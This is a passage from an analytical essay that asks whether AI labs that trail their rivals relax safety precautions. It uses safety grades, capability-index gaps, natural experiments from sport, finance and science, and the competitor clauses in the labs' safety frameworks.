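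The grades also don't account for growing hazard, because the reviewers use a fixed scale while the models become more capable. Between the two cut-off dates, Meta's best model gained 19.5 points on the ECI, about the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, when the index was new, a 5-point gain went with roughly a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete. If that still held, Meta's best model could handle tasks about 15 times as long at the second date as at the first. Meta's grade rose by 0.22, which looks small by comparison. Meta could have become more careful by the institute's standards but more reckless by the definition used here, if its models improved faster than its precautions.

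### How much twenty grades can show

The earlier editions allow the same calculation twice more for each lab. The changes below are relative to the average of the leading three labs.

| Period | Meta's gap | Meta's grade | xAI's gap | xAI's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to July 2025 | +6.9 | −0.09 | +0.6 | −0.02 |
| July to December 2025 | +2.2 | −0.15 | −3.6 | −0.25 |
| December 2025 to July 2026 | −9.2 | +0.26 | +5.1 | −0.48 |

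If falling behind makes labs careless, the gap and the grade should move in opposite directions. They do in five of the six cases. If the directions were random, five or more cases would fit this pattern about one time in nine. One of the five, xAI in early 2025, is weak evidence because neither its gap nor its grade moved much.

xAI is the exception. It caught up in the second half of 2025, thanks to Grok 4, and its overall grade dropped relative to the leaders'. Its grade for risk assessment rose from F to D, partly because it disclosed more about its tests, but its grade for current harms fell from D+ to F. A single overall grade doesn't show that these two kinds of care changed in opposite directions.

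A regression can use all 20 grades at once, with a separate baseline for each lab and each edition. By that estimate, a lab's grade falls by 0.026 for each extra point of gap, or about 0.03 for each month behind. Comparing the five labs with one another in June 2026 gave a drop of 0.18 for each month behind, six times as much. Most of the link between position and grade therefore disappears when each lab is compared with itself. At the regression's rate, the 4.8 months that separated Meta and xAI from the leading three would account for about 0.14 of the 1.33-point difference in grade.

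That estimate is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, scaled to 4.8 months, runs from a loss of 0.40 points to a gain of 0.11, and it should be wider because the usual formula treats the 20 grades as more independent than they are. Errors in the ECI scores also push the estimate towards zero. This effect is stronger here than in a cross-lab comparison because a lab's gap varies less over time than gaps differ between labs.

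The estimate depends mostly on xAI's grade for 2026. The other 19 grades alone give an estimate of 0.007 a month, less than a quarter as large. The 2026 grade is also the only one xAI has received without answering the questionnaire.

The panel has twenty grades from five labs but effectively only two or three changes of position, at two companies. OpenAI led the ECI at all four dates, so its gap never changed, and the other labs' gaps are all measured from OpenAI. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the other four labs' gaps widened by 3.2 points in a day. Only three of the changes between editions exceed five points: Meta's slide in the first half of 2025, Meta's recovery in 2026 and xAI's slide in 2026. Even these are not fully separate, because Meta's slide prompted the overhaul that produced its recovery.

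### The summer of 2026

xAI and Meta both gained ground soon after the evidence for the 2026 grades closed. The Decoder's *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT-5.5* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 scored 16 points higher than Grok 4.3 on the Intelligence Index. By mid-July, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted six labs at the front, including xAI and Meta; until June there had been two. In early August the two companies tied for third among American labs, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). A week later Grok 4.6 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and on September 2 the public version of Meta's next model did too, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026).

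The gap narrowed, but whether it closed depends on the index. The ECI shows a smaller recovery. From early June to the end of August, xAI's gap shrank from 9.6 points to 6.3 and Meta's from 9.2 to 7.3, which still left them five and six months behind, respectively. A Meta employee told Axios that the company still felt behind the leading labs, and a portfolio manager, John Belton, would not say that either company had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic. The leaders also had stronger unreleased models.

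If position matters, xAI and Meta should have become more careful as they caught up. No safety grade covers the months since, so we can't directly compare their precautions before and after August. From the outside, they don't appear to have become more cautious. Meta took 92 days to follow Muse Spark with version 1.1, then 27 days to release 1.2 and 28 more to release 1.3. xAI took 82 days to go from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 and 35 to go from 4.5 to 4.6, after which Musk promised the next version within three to four weeks. Shorter intervals leave less time for testing, although a modest update may need less. Meta also returned to releasing open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a laptop and so probably less dangerous than Meta's best models.

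The next edition of the index could test the claim if the two labs are still closer to the front when evidence collection ends. The regression on all 20 grades predicts that if xAI recovers 3.3 points, its grade will rise by less than 0.1, too little to notice. The steeper slope from xAI's own fall predicts a rise of about 0.3. xAI might gain that much just by answering the questionnaire again, so the comparison should use the four domains that depend less on it.

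A faster check would be to run FAR.AI's Grok 4.5 test on Grok 4.6 and its successors. The results would show whether xAI strengthened its safeguards as it caught up.

Following releases instead of editions would be even better. Between February and early September 2026, xAI and Meta together released eight flagship models, counting minor versions, while the institute graded each company once. For every release, an analyst could record the gap on that day, how long outsiders had to test the model, and whether the safety report came out with it. That would give several observations for each change of position, and the dates would show whether the lab's position or its safety practices changed first.

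## Using outside shocks and separate products to isolate position

Even a complete record of releases would not show whether another factor, such as Meta's new head of AI, had changed both a lab's position and its precautions. To rule that out, an analyst needs either a change in position caused by something outside the lab or a comparison between two products of the same lab.

Suppose a factory fire delays the chips that one of two similar labs had ordered, and that lab falls four months behind. The fire had nothing to do with the lab's founder, customers or attitude to risk, so if the lab then halves its test period and the other lab doesn't, falling behind is the most likely reason. A position shock like this fire helps separate the effect of position from the effects of other traits, as the lottery for a head start does in the race game, but nobody has to run an experiment.

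The reasoning holds only if the shock is unrelated to how careful the lab was before and affects precautions only by changing the lab's position. The fire would not meet the second condition if the lab had needed the missing chips for its safety tests. Researchers have looked for comparable shocks in sport, finance and science, where there are far more competitors.

### Weightlifters who drop a few places

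In a weightlifting competition, athletes get three attempts at each of two lifts and announce the weight before each attempt. Only the heaviest successful attempt at each lift counts, so announcing a heavier weight is riskier. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) used these announcements to measure risk-taking at the Olympics and the world and European championships from 1990 to 2006, with 41,550 observations of 3,763 athletes.

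Strong athletes rank higher and also lift more, so comparing different athletes would have been misleading. Genakos and Pagliero compared the same athlete at different points in a single competition, which keeps ability, coach and training the same. This was possible because attempts often fail and places change a lot. An athlete's best and worst places during one competition are 6.4 apart on average.

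Athletes in sixth place announce a weight at least 1.8 kg heavier than they would in first place, half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. The effect shrinks further down the ranking, and below 17th place athletes take no more risk than leaders do. A simpler calculation that ignores how an athlete's earlier choices and results affect rank gives only 0.9 kg for sixth place, half as much.

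Stafford and colleagues' model predicts that, under intense rivalry, risk-taking rises and then falls as distance grows. Athletes also announce more in fourth place than in third, the last place that earns a medal, so they respond to the value of a place as well as to how far behind they are.

Not every sport shows this. *Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* describes a natural experiment in which professional teams that were behind did not take the extra risks that theory predicted. Weightlifting is also an imperfect comparison for AI development, because a lab that gambles endangers other people, while a weightlifter risks only his own score.

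### Mutual funds that are behind at midyear

A mutual fund invests money for many customers. strategy+business' *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry* reports that new customers flock to last year's best funds, but the worst funds stay about the same size. A manager who is behind in July therefore has little to lose by taking big risks for the rest of the year.

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, tested this on 334 American growth funds, treating each calendar year as a separate race. They sorted the funds into four groups by whether a fund's return up to midyear was above or below the median, and whether its volatility (how much its returns swing) then rose by more or less than the median. If position made no difference, each group should contain a quarter of the funds. Instead, the funds that were behind tended to raise their volatility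 more than those that were ahead.

The result did not survive better data. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the analysis with daily returns instead of monthly ones, and the pattern disappeared. The cause was autocorrelation, a tendency for one day's return to resemble the next day's. If ρ is the correlation between the two, then roughly

monthly variance = number of days × daily variance × (1 + 2ρ)

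Volatility is the square root of variance. If ρ rises from 0 to 0.1, a fund's monthly volatility rises by almost 10% even though its daily swings are no larger. In monthly data, the fund's managers therefore appear to have started taking more risk.

*Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) used more recent daily data, from 1999 to 2022, and found a third result. Leading funds cut their annual volatility after June by 0.42 percentage points relative to funds in the middle, and trailing funds cut theirs by 0.34 points. The cuts were largest at funds with a big lead. Chen et al. argue that managers who are far ahead protect their lead, and that those far behind may fear losing their jobs.

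Falling behind made managers more cautious than those in the middle, but they still took slightly more risk than those at the top. Comparing only the top and bottom would therefore have wrongly suggested that falling behind makes managers gamble. The leading AI labs might likewise have better safety grades because a lead lets them take more care, not because falling behind has made other labs careless. Telling these explanations apart requires a middle group, and five labs are hardly enough to provide one. Busse's correction also shows that coarse data can mislead, and safety grades that come out once or twice a year are much coarser than monthly returns.

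### Scientists inside and outside a race

Biologists compete to be first to determine a protein's three-dimensional structure. They deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that also records objective measures of each structure's quality. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used the archive to test whether racing leads to worse work.

Hill and Stein used what biologists already knew about each protein to predict how often other scientists would cite its structure. Scientists were more likely to race to solve important proteins, at the 90th percentile of this prediction, than unimportant ones, at the 10th. They also finished the important structures over two months sooner, and the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. But the quality might be lower because important proteins are harder to get right.

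Hill and Stein therefore needed scientists who worked on the same kinds of protein without racing. They found them in structural genomics groups, whose publicly funded task is to cover as many different proteins as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they have less reason to worry about coming second. The calculation is

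effect of racing = (important − unimportant, racing scientists) − (important − unimportant, structural genomics groups)

Racing scientists' quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower for important proteins. Quality in the structural genomics groups was also about 0.3 lower, which may reflect the difficulty of the proteins, so the difference between the two is about 0.4 standard deviations. The structural genomics groups took almost two months longer on important proteins, while racing scientists took about two and a half months less, so racing saved over four months, or 20%.

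The quality gap also remained when Hill and Stein compared each lead researcher's important projects with the same researcher's other projects, so careless scientists choosing fashionable proteins can't explain it. The corresponding worry about AI labs is that careless founders run the trailing ones.

This is the best evidence from any of these fields that competition makes people cut corners, and it supports the view that racing lowers everybody's standards. It doesn't show the effect of being behind, because the scientists can't see how far their rivals have got and so don't know who is trailing. AI also has no counterpart to the structural genomics groups, because nobody trains leading models outside the race. Safe Superintelligence comes closest, but it had no public model by late August 2026.

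Hill and Stein's last test would be easier to copy. They asked scientists to imagine a project and told them, at random, either that another team was almost certainly working on it or that probably nobody was. Those who expected a rival said they would finish sooner and run fewer quality checks. A survey could similarly ask AI lab staff to imagine a release and tell them, at random, that a rival's model is six months ahead or six months behind. This would measure what staff think they would do, though some might give the answer they know looks responsible.

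### When a rival releases a better model

Google's release of Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025 put OpenAI 2.8 points behind Google on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), although OpenAI had done nothing that day to cause the change. By Epoch AI's scores, the lead passed from one lab to another nine times between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of August 2026.

| Date | Model that took the lead | Lab overtaken | Margin in ECI points | Days until that lab led again |
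|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 29, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | OpenAI | 0.3 | 40 |
| April 9, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | Anthropic | 1.1 | 72 |
| June 20, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenAI | 1.2 | 84 |
| September 12, 2024 | o1-mini | Anthropic | 6.6 | 635 |
| March 31, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI | 2.0 | 16 |
| April 16, 2025 | o3 | Google | 2.4 | 216 |
| November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | OpenAI | 2.8 | 23 |
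| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Google | 2.0 | not by August 2026 |
| June 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | OpenAI | 0.8 | not by August 2026 |

No lab can build a leading model from nothing in 16 or 23 days, so OpenAI must have been well advanced with o3 and GPT-5.2 when Google overtook it. Models already in development when a rival pulls ahead make the cleanest test, because the lab has usually planned their safety tests by then and the analyst can compare the planned test time with the actual time. Models that the same lab finished just before the surprise serve as controls. GPT-5.1, for instance, came out five days before Gemini 3 Pro, too early for Google's release to have affected its tests.

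In reaction to Gemini 3 Pro, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI staff at the start of December 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported. He wanted them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and put off other projects, including advertising. So the shock changed what people at OpenAI worked on, but there is no public information on whether it also shortened the tests of GPT-5.2.

The release dates can't show whether falling behind made OpenAI rush. GPT-5.2 came 28 days after GPT-5.1, compared with 98 days between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which looks like haste. But GPT-5.4 also came 28 days after its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Codex, in early 2026, when OpenAI was in the lead.

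More is known about test times in the spring of 2025. Google took the lead 11 days before the *Financial Times* reported, on April 11, that OpenAI's testers now had only days for testing. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One tester called the change reckless and thought OpenAI should have been getting more cautious, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

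The practice that people described on April 11 probably began before March 31, while OpenAI was still ahead, so the timing is weaker evidence for the claim than it looks. The usual comparison is with the six months of testing that GPT-4 got, but much else changed in the more than two years between. OpenAI's defense was that it used automated tests and also tested nearly finished models. If it was right, a day of testing in 2025 achieved more than a day in 2022, and some of the work took place before the count of days began. OpenAI had shown o3 in December 2024, almost four months before releasing it, so it had time for longer tests if the model was close to its final form. We don't have the test times for o1 and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released while it led or nearly led. If testers had weeks for those models and days for o3, losing the lead would be a serious possible explanation.

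Documentation is easier to check than test time, because anyone can see whether a safety report comes out with the model. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025 without a safety report because, the company said, it was not a frontier model. The ECI supports that claim, since GPT-4.1 scored five points lower than o1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. Its missing report is therefore weaker evidence of recklessness than a missing report for o3 would have been.

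A surprise release can mislead in other ways, too. Rumours may reach a lab weeks ahead, so that it changes its plans before the official date. The release may also show what the public will tolerate, as ChatGPT's did, or reduce the added risk of releasing another model of the same strength. Either could lead a lab to test less even if it didn't mind being behind. There is also no unaffected group of rivals for comparison, because a new record widens every other lab's gap by the same number of points. And xAI and Meta, the labs that prompted the claim, have never held the lead, so we can't observe how they respond to losing it.

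### How many changes of lead would be enough

If someone obtained the test times, they could record, for every change of lead, whether the overtaken lab's next model had a shorter test than its previous one. If losing the lead made no difference, shorter and longer tests should occur equally often. The sign test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be in that case.

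GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 appear to have taken the lead in turn since August 2026, which makes 11 changes, so 12 is a realistic number to plan for. Twelve coin tosses can come out in 2¹², or 4,096, equally likely ways. In 66 of these, exactly two tosses are tails, in 12 exactly one is, and in one none is. So

chance of 10 or more heads = (66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 0.019

An equally lopsided split in the other direction, with labs testing for longer, would be just as surprising, so a two-sided test doubles the figure to 0.039, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Nine out of 12 would not meet that threshold. There are 220 ways to get exactly nine heads, which brings the number of ways to get nine or more to 299 out of 4,096. That is a chance of 0.073, or 0.146 when doubled.

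If labs that lost the lead really did shorten their tests three times out of four, the study would have only a 39% chance of reaching the threshold of 10 out of 12. To raise that chance to 80%, it would need about 30 changes of lead, and the threshold would be 21 in the same direction. At the rate in the table, collecting 30 would take more than 11 years.

The coin-flip comparison also assumes that, if falling behind had no effect, an overtaken lab would be as likely to lengthen its tests as to shorten them. That may not be true. If every lab has been shortening its tests, perhaps because automation makes them faster, most overtaken labs will have shortened theirs too. We could correct for this by counting a change of lead as "shorter" only if the overtaken lab cut its test time by more than the new leader did. This would cancel out a trend that all labs share, but not a trend at OpenAI alone,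 and OpenAI was the lab overtaken in five of the nine cases. Some of the nine may not be real changes of lead, since a margin of 0.3 or 0.8 points is well within the error of the scores.

### Failed training runs, chip shortages and export limits

Other kinds of bad luck could push a lab much further back than a rival's release does. Statisticians call an outside event that they use in this way an instrument. The estimate is a ratio:

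position effect = change in precautions after the event / change in gap after the event

If a chip shortage puts some labs 4 ECI points further behind and lowers their safety grades by 0.2, both relative to labs the shortage didn't affect, the estimated effect is a loss of 0.05 per point of gap. But if half of that fall happened because the labs no longer had enough chips to run safety tests, the true effect of position is 0.025 per point. The error is larger when the instrument barely changes the gap. If the lack of chips for testing still lowered grades by 0.1 but the gap grew by only 1 point, the estimate would be too large by 0.1 per point.

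The outside push in Hill and Stein's study was weak. They used species as an instrument because human proteins matter more for medicine and so attract more races than similar proteins from other species. But being human raised a protein's chance of a race by only 3.3 percentage points. Taken literally, the instrument estimate implies that going from no chance of a race to a certain one would lower quality by 7 standard deviations, compared with 0.02 in an ordinary regression. Hill and Stein call going from no chance to certainty an extreme comparison. For a change of 3.3 points, the estimate implies a drop of 0.2 standard deviations. They also checked whether species could affect quality other than through races, and found that human proteins were, if anything, slightly simpler than the others.

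Of the available shocks, a training run that fails because of a hardware fault is the closest to pure bad luck. Labs rarely announce such failures, so outsiders mostly see a late release or a disappointing model and have to guess the reason. The failure also costs money, which may affect safety spending directly. It may give the safety team spare time, or leave the lab with a weaker model that needs fewer tests. If careless managers have more failed runs, the failures aren't random. An analyst would need the lab's own record of what went wrong, and would have to discard every failure that better management could have prevented.

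Chip shortages are easier to trace in public records, such as company accounts and suppliers' delivery dates. A delay at one supplier affects only the labs that depend on it. But a lab may run short because it ordered too few chips, and a shortage can directly limit safety tests and misuse filters, which run on the same chips as everything else. Looking only at precautions that need almost no computing, such as publishing the safety report on time, would partly avoid this second problem. A shortage could even make a lab more careful for a while, if staff spend the wait testing a finished model that they can't yet offer to millions of users.

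Export limits are useful here because a foreign government sets them for reasons unrelated to how careful any particular Chinese lab is. Epoch AI estimates that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. That looks like a large shock to Chinese labs' position.

This test has three problems. First, the United States introduced the main controls in October 2022, more than two years before the first safety grades, so there are no comparable grades from before the controls. Second, the controls hit all Chinese labs at once, and comparing those labs with American ones brings in differences in law, language and politics unrelated to position. Third, the controls affect position less than one might expect. Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157.3 on the ECI, more than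 any model that xAI or Meta had released by the end of August. A better test would compare Chinese labs that had stockpiled chips before a new restriction with Chinese labs that hadn't. However, labs keep the size of their stockpiles secret for commercial reasons, and in some cases revealing it might also carry legal risk.

### Two products under the same board

A lab can be ahead with one product and behind with another. The two products share the same founder, board, bank account and national law, so none of these can explain a difference in how carefully the lab treats them.

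OpenAI was in this position in August 2025. GPT-5, whose weights OpenAI keeps private, ranked first on the ECI when it was released. Two days earlier, OpenAI had released gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download and which trailed the best downloadable model, from Alibaba. If falling behind makes a lab careless, OpenAI should have taken less care over gpt-oss-120b than over GPT-5. In one respect it took more care, since Altman had postponed gpt-oss-120b in July, saying that OpenAI needed time for additional safety tests.

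That test is unfair, however, because a downloadable model needs more precautions than an equally strong closed one, whatever its position. Alibaba's situation was the reverse, which makes it possible to correct for this difference. The margins below come from Epoch AI's scores and are measured against the strongest rival of the same type.

| Lab | Closed model | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
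| OpenAI | GPT-5, ahead by 2.6 points | gpt-oss-120b, behind by 5.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max, behind by 4.7 | Qwen3 Thinking, ahead by 3.5 |

Let w be the extra precautions that any lab takes with a downloadable model, and b the precautions that it drops when a product is behind. Then

OpenAI: downloadable − closed = w − b

Alibaba: downloadable − closed = w + b

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves 2b, so the position effect, b, is half the difference between them. Suppose that, on a checklist of ten precautions, OpenAI scored 8 for its closed model and 9 for its downloadable one, and Alibaba scored 3 and 5. OpenAI's difference is 1 and Alibaba's is 2, so b is 0.5. Being behind would have lowered the score of OpenAI's downloadable model by half a point, even though that model still scored higher than its closed one.

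Nobody has published such a checklist for these four models, but much of the material exists. Safety reports and release dates are public, and the downloadable models will stay available for anyone to test. Outsiders can't see how many people worked on each model's safety or for how long. They also can't be sure that w is the same at both labs, which the subtraction requires. An American company may fear a scandal over a downloadable model more than a Chinese company does, or less.

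A deeper problem is that pressure may spread across products, because investors and boards judge the whole company. A lab whose main model leads may not care much that a side project trails, and a lab whose main model trails may rush everything, including the product in which it is ahead. In both cases the lab would treat the two products similarly, and comparing them would miss a real effect of position on the company. A positive result would therefore be stronger evidence for an effect than a null result would be against one.

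The same idea works within a single model. GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics and trailed in software engineering. Labs usually test separately for different dangers, so an analyst could check whether a lab tests less thoroughly for misuse in the fields where its model is behind. But a model that is worse at programming is probably less useful to a hacker, so lighter testing there might be sensible.

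### Precautions that take no time

The usual explanation for why a trailing lab would be careless is that it is in a hurry and skips tests because they delay the release. But some precautions don't cause delay. A lab can promise not to punish employees who report dangers, publish the rules for reporting them, and name the person who can stop a release. If xAI and Meta are as weak on these precautions as they are on testing, haste is a poor explanation for their record, while indifference among their leaders would explain both weaknesses.

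The safety grades allow a rough version of this test. Risk assessment, which covers pre-release tests, takes time, while governance, which includes whistleblower protection, mostly doesn't. With the letter grades converted to numbers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind led Meta and xAI by the following averages.

| Edition | Risk assessment | Governance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1.8 | 1.2 | +0.5 |
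| July 2026 | 1.3 | 1.6 | −0.3 |

The differences are calculated from unrounded figures. In December the two trailing labs were further behind on the precautions that take time than on governance, as we would expect if they were rushing. In July they were further behind on governance, largely because xAI's governance grade had dropped to an F after it stopped answering the questionnaire. The sign of the difference therefore depends on which labs answered. In both editions the gap in governance was more than a full letter grade, which is hard to explain by a rush to release models. If governance is a fair measure of a lab's general attitude, then in December attitude explained about two-thirds of the gap in risk assessment and haste at most a third.

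Governance grades may not be a fair measure, because they also cover legal structure, which a lab largely settles when it is founded. A better version of the test would use individual precautions, recording when the lab adopted each one and estimating how many days it adds to a release. The institute's questionnaire already covers whistleblowing policies, and the labs' safety frameworks are public, so an analyst could fill in much of the list now. How managers treat employees who speak up usually stays secret until somebody sues, as Devin Kim sued xAI. California's law has protected some of these employees since January 2026, so an analyst should count only the protections a lab offers beyond the legal minimum.

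Even a clear finding would rule out only haste, not other effects of position. A lab that is behind and looking for investors may not want its staff to talk to outsiders, because bad news would hurt it more than it would hurt the leader. It might then weaken its whistleblower rules, even though doing so saves no time. An analyst could check this by looking at when the rules changed. If a lab had poor rules before it fell behind and kept them after it caught up, position is unlikely to be the cause.

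## What labs' policies and insiders say about rivals

If a lab weakens its whistleblower rules a month after falling behind, the timing fits the claim, but its managers may have had another reason. The best evidence of their reasons is what they wrote at the time, followed by what they and their colleagues said later.

### Testing a cause in a single case

Political scientists who study one war or revolution can't rerun it with one thing changed, so they look for evidence that a particular cause would have left behind. Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) sorts this evidence by how much it would prove if found.

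A hoop test looks for evidence that must be present if the claim is true. For example, a murder suspect must have been in town on the day of the killing to be guilty. If he was abroad, he is innocent, but being in town doesn't make him guilty. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that is hard to explain unless the claim is true, such as the suspect standing over the body with a gun. Few murderers are caught like that, so the absence of such evidence proves little.

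Suppose a lab that has fallen behind cuts its tests from six weeks to two. Its position can be the reason only if its managers believed they were behind, whatever the ECI showed, so checking for that belief is a hoop test. A smoking gun would be a memo in which the head of the lab accepts two weeks because a rival is ahead and promises to return to six once the lab catches up.

A rule of probability gives the weight of each piece of evidence:

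odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance if it is false)

The table starts from even odds and uses invented chances.

| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the claim if found | If not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers believed they were behind | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Memo that gives the rival's lead as the reason | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

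The last column assumes that the analyst would have seen the evidence if it existed. Labs keep most of their files secret, so failing to find a memo usually means even less than the table suggests.

Policies are useful for another reason: in them, a lab can write down in advance what it would do in each position.

### What Anthropic promises when it has a lead

An appendix to Anthropic's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, lists promises that depend on what competitors do.

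| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until its lead is gone |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of that kind | To reduce risk at least as much as they do, and to delay until it can |
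| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" refers to models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or to a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is probably due to automated research. The duty to delay in the first row lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

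This is strong, though not conclusive, evidence that a lab's position affects what it promises. If Anthropic lost its lead, its founders, board and customers would be the same the next day, but it would be committed to a delay only if its competitors were careful. It could still choose to pause, and writes that it would strongly consider doing so.

The effect differs from the one in the popular claim. Anthropic is released from its promise if a careless competitor is about to draw level, even while Anthropic is still ahead. Being behind wouldn't release it if every competitor ahead were careful. If Anthropic built a highly capable model a year after three careful rivals, it would still have to match their precautions before going further. The lead clause most resembles the version of Armstrong and colleagues' race in which all capabilities are public and the leader's safety depends on how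 far behind the runner-up is.

Anthropic doesn't define a significant lead, and it warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. Two companies with the same lead could read the clause differently, and the more careful one would probably be the one to call its lead significant.

Other rules in the policy could produce better evidence later. If Anthropic decides that the risk from AI across the industry is high but goes ahead partly because it would add little to that risk, it must publish how it compared its models and safeguards with its competitors'. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Analysts would have a dated account of how much rivals mattered to a particular decision.

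### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic introduced this system on February 24, 2026. Until then it had promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how the exceptions to that promise grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act.

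Before the rewrite, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could lower them if a rival was careless. Now it begins with weaker ones and promises stronger ones only if its rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic kept the safeguards already in place, including filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. It dropped promises about later models. For example, protecting their weights from theft by hostile states became a recommendation for the whole industry.

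Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". A week before the rewrite, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Amodei had admitted the company struggled to balance safety with commercial pressure.

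Some of the reasons would exist even if Anthropic had no competitors. Under the old rules, if Anthropic found that a model had crossed a threshold, it could be forced to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop, which gave it a motive to avoid that finding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that the highest standards of security can't currently be met.

The claim that falling behind caused the rewrite does badly on the hoop test. Anthropic was about three months behind OpenAI on the ECI at the end of March, but it had the highest rating on Arena, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought it was arguably in the lead. Anthropic writes in the current policy that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and others race past, "has not yet arisen". It weakened its promise because it expected to lose ground by keeping it, and a lab in the lead can have that motive as easily as one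 that is behind.

Critics dispute how much the company needed to change. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that admitting the change was better than quietly breaking the promise later. But he thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and he worries that pointing to worse competitors will become an excuse for going ahead with almost anything. He also notes that the old exception applied when someone else had crossed a threshold, or was about to, whereas Anthropic is now willing to cross one first. The lead clause limits this only if Anthropic's lead is large. In a follow-up post, he writes that Anthropic commits to safety if it is ahead, "then and only then".

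The rewrite's value as evidence also depends on how firm the old promise was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that the company could always revise the policy and that the text had always allowed for rivals who didn't make similar commitments, though he concedes that readers could easily get a different impression. In a comment on the LessWrong copy, Oliver Habryka replies that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. If Habryka is right, competition undid a firm commitment. But if the promise was always conditional, the rewrite mostly made an existing condition easier to see and is weaker evidence that competition made anyone less careful.

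Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they value the regular risk reports the company must now publish. But they fear other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return.

### Behind, careless or close

A lab can lower its precautions because it is behind, because a rival is careless, or because a rival is close. A leading lab can also have a careless or close rival, so only being behind would make trailing labs less cautious than leading ones.

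In the Preparedness Framework it published in April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Because the trigger is a rival's release, OpenAI could use the clause even while leading, and it regained the lead on the ECI the day after it published the framework.

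Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended its safeguards to the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them. This condition, too, depends on what rivals do, whether they are ahead or behind.

Meta's framework from the same month comes closest to making a lab's precautions depend on its position in the race. Meta reserved its highest level of risk for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model can't uniquely enable something that a rival's model already makes possible, so the further behind Meta was, the fewer of its models would reach that level. Under this rule, two labs with the same model and the same attitude to risk could have to take different precautions because one finished a year later. But the rule applies the marginal-risk argument,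 which a lab could follow without being in any hurry.

The safety index's reviewers saw no procedure at xAI that ties danger tests to release decisions, so a clause of this kind would have had few requirements to relax there.

Karnofsky had earlier suggested a clause that combines two of the reasons. In a passage that commenters quote under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he proposed letting a company drop its commitments if someone who didn't share them was close to building more capable models. Anthropic's current policy has much the same effect.

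| Reason to lower precautions | Where it appears | Can it apply to a leader? |
|---|---|---|
| A rival is careless | OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025, Anthropic before 2026 | Yes |
| A careless rival is close | Karnofsky's proposal, Anthropic since February 2026 | Yes |
| The lab is behind | Indirectly at Meta in 2025 | No |

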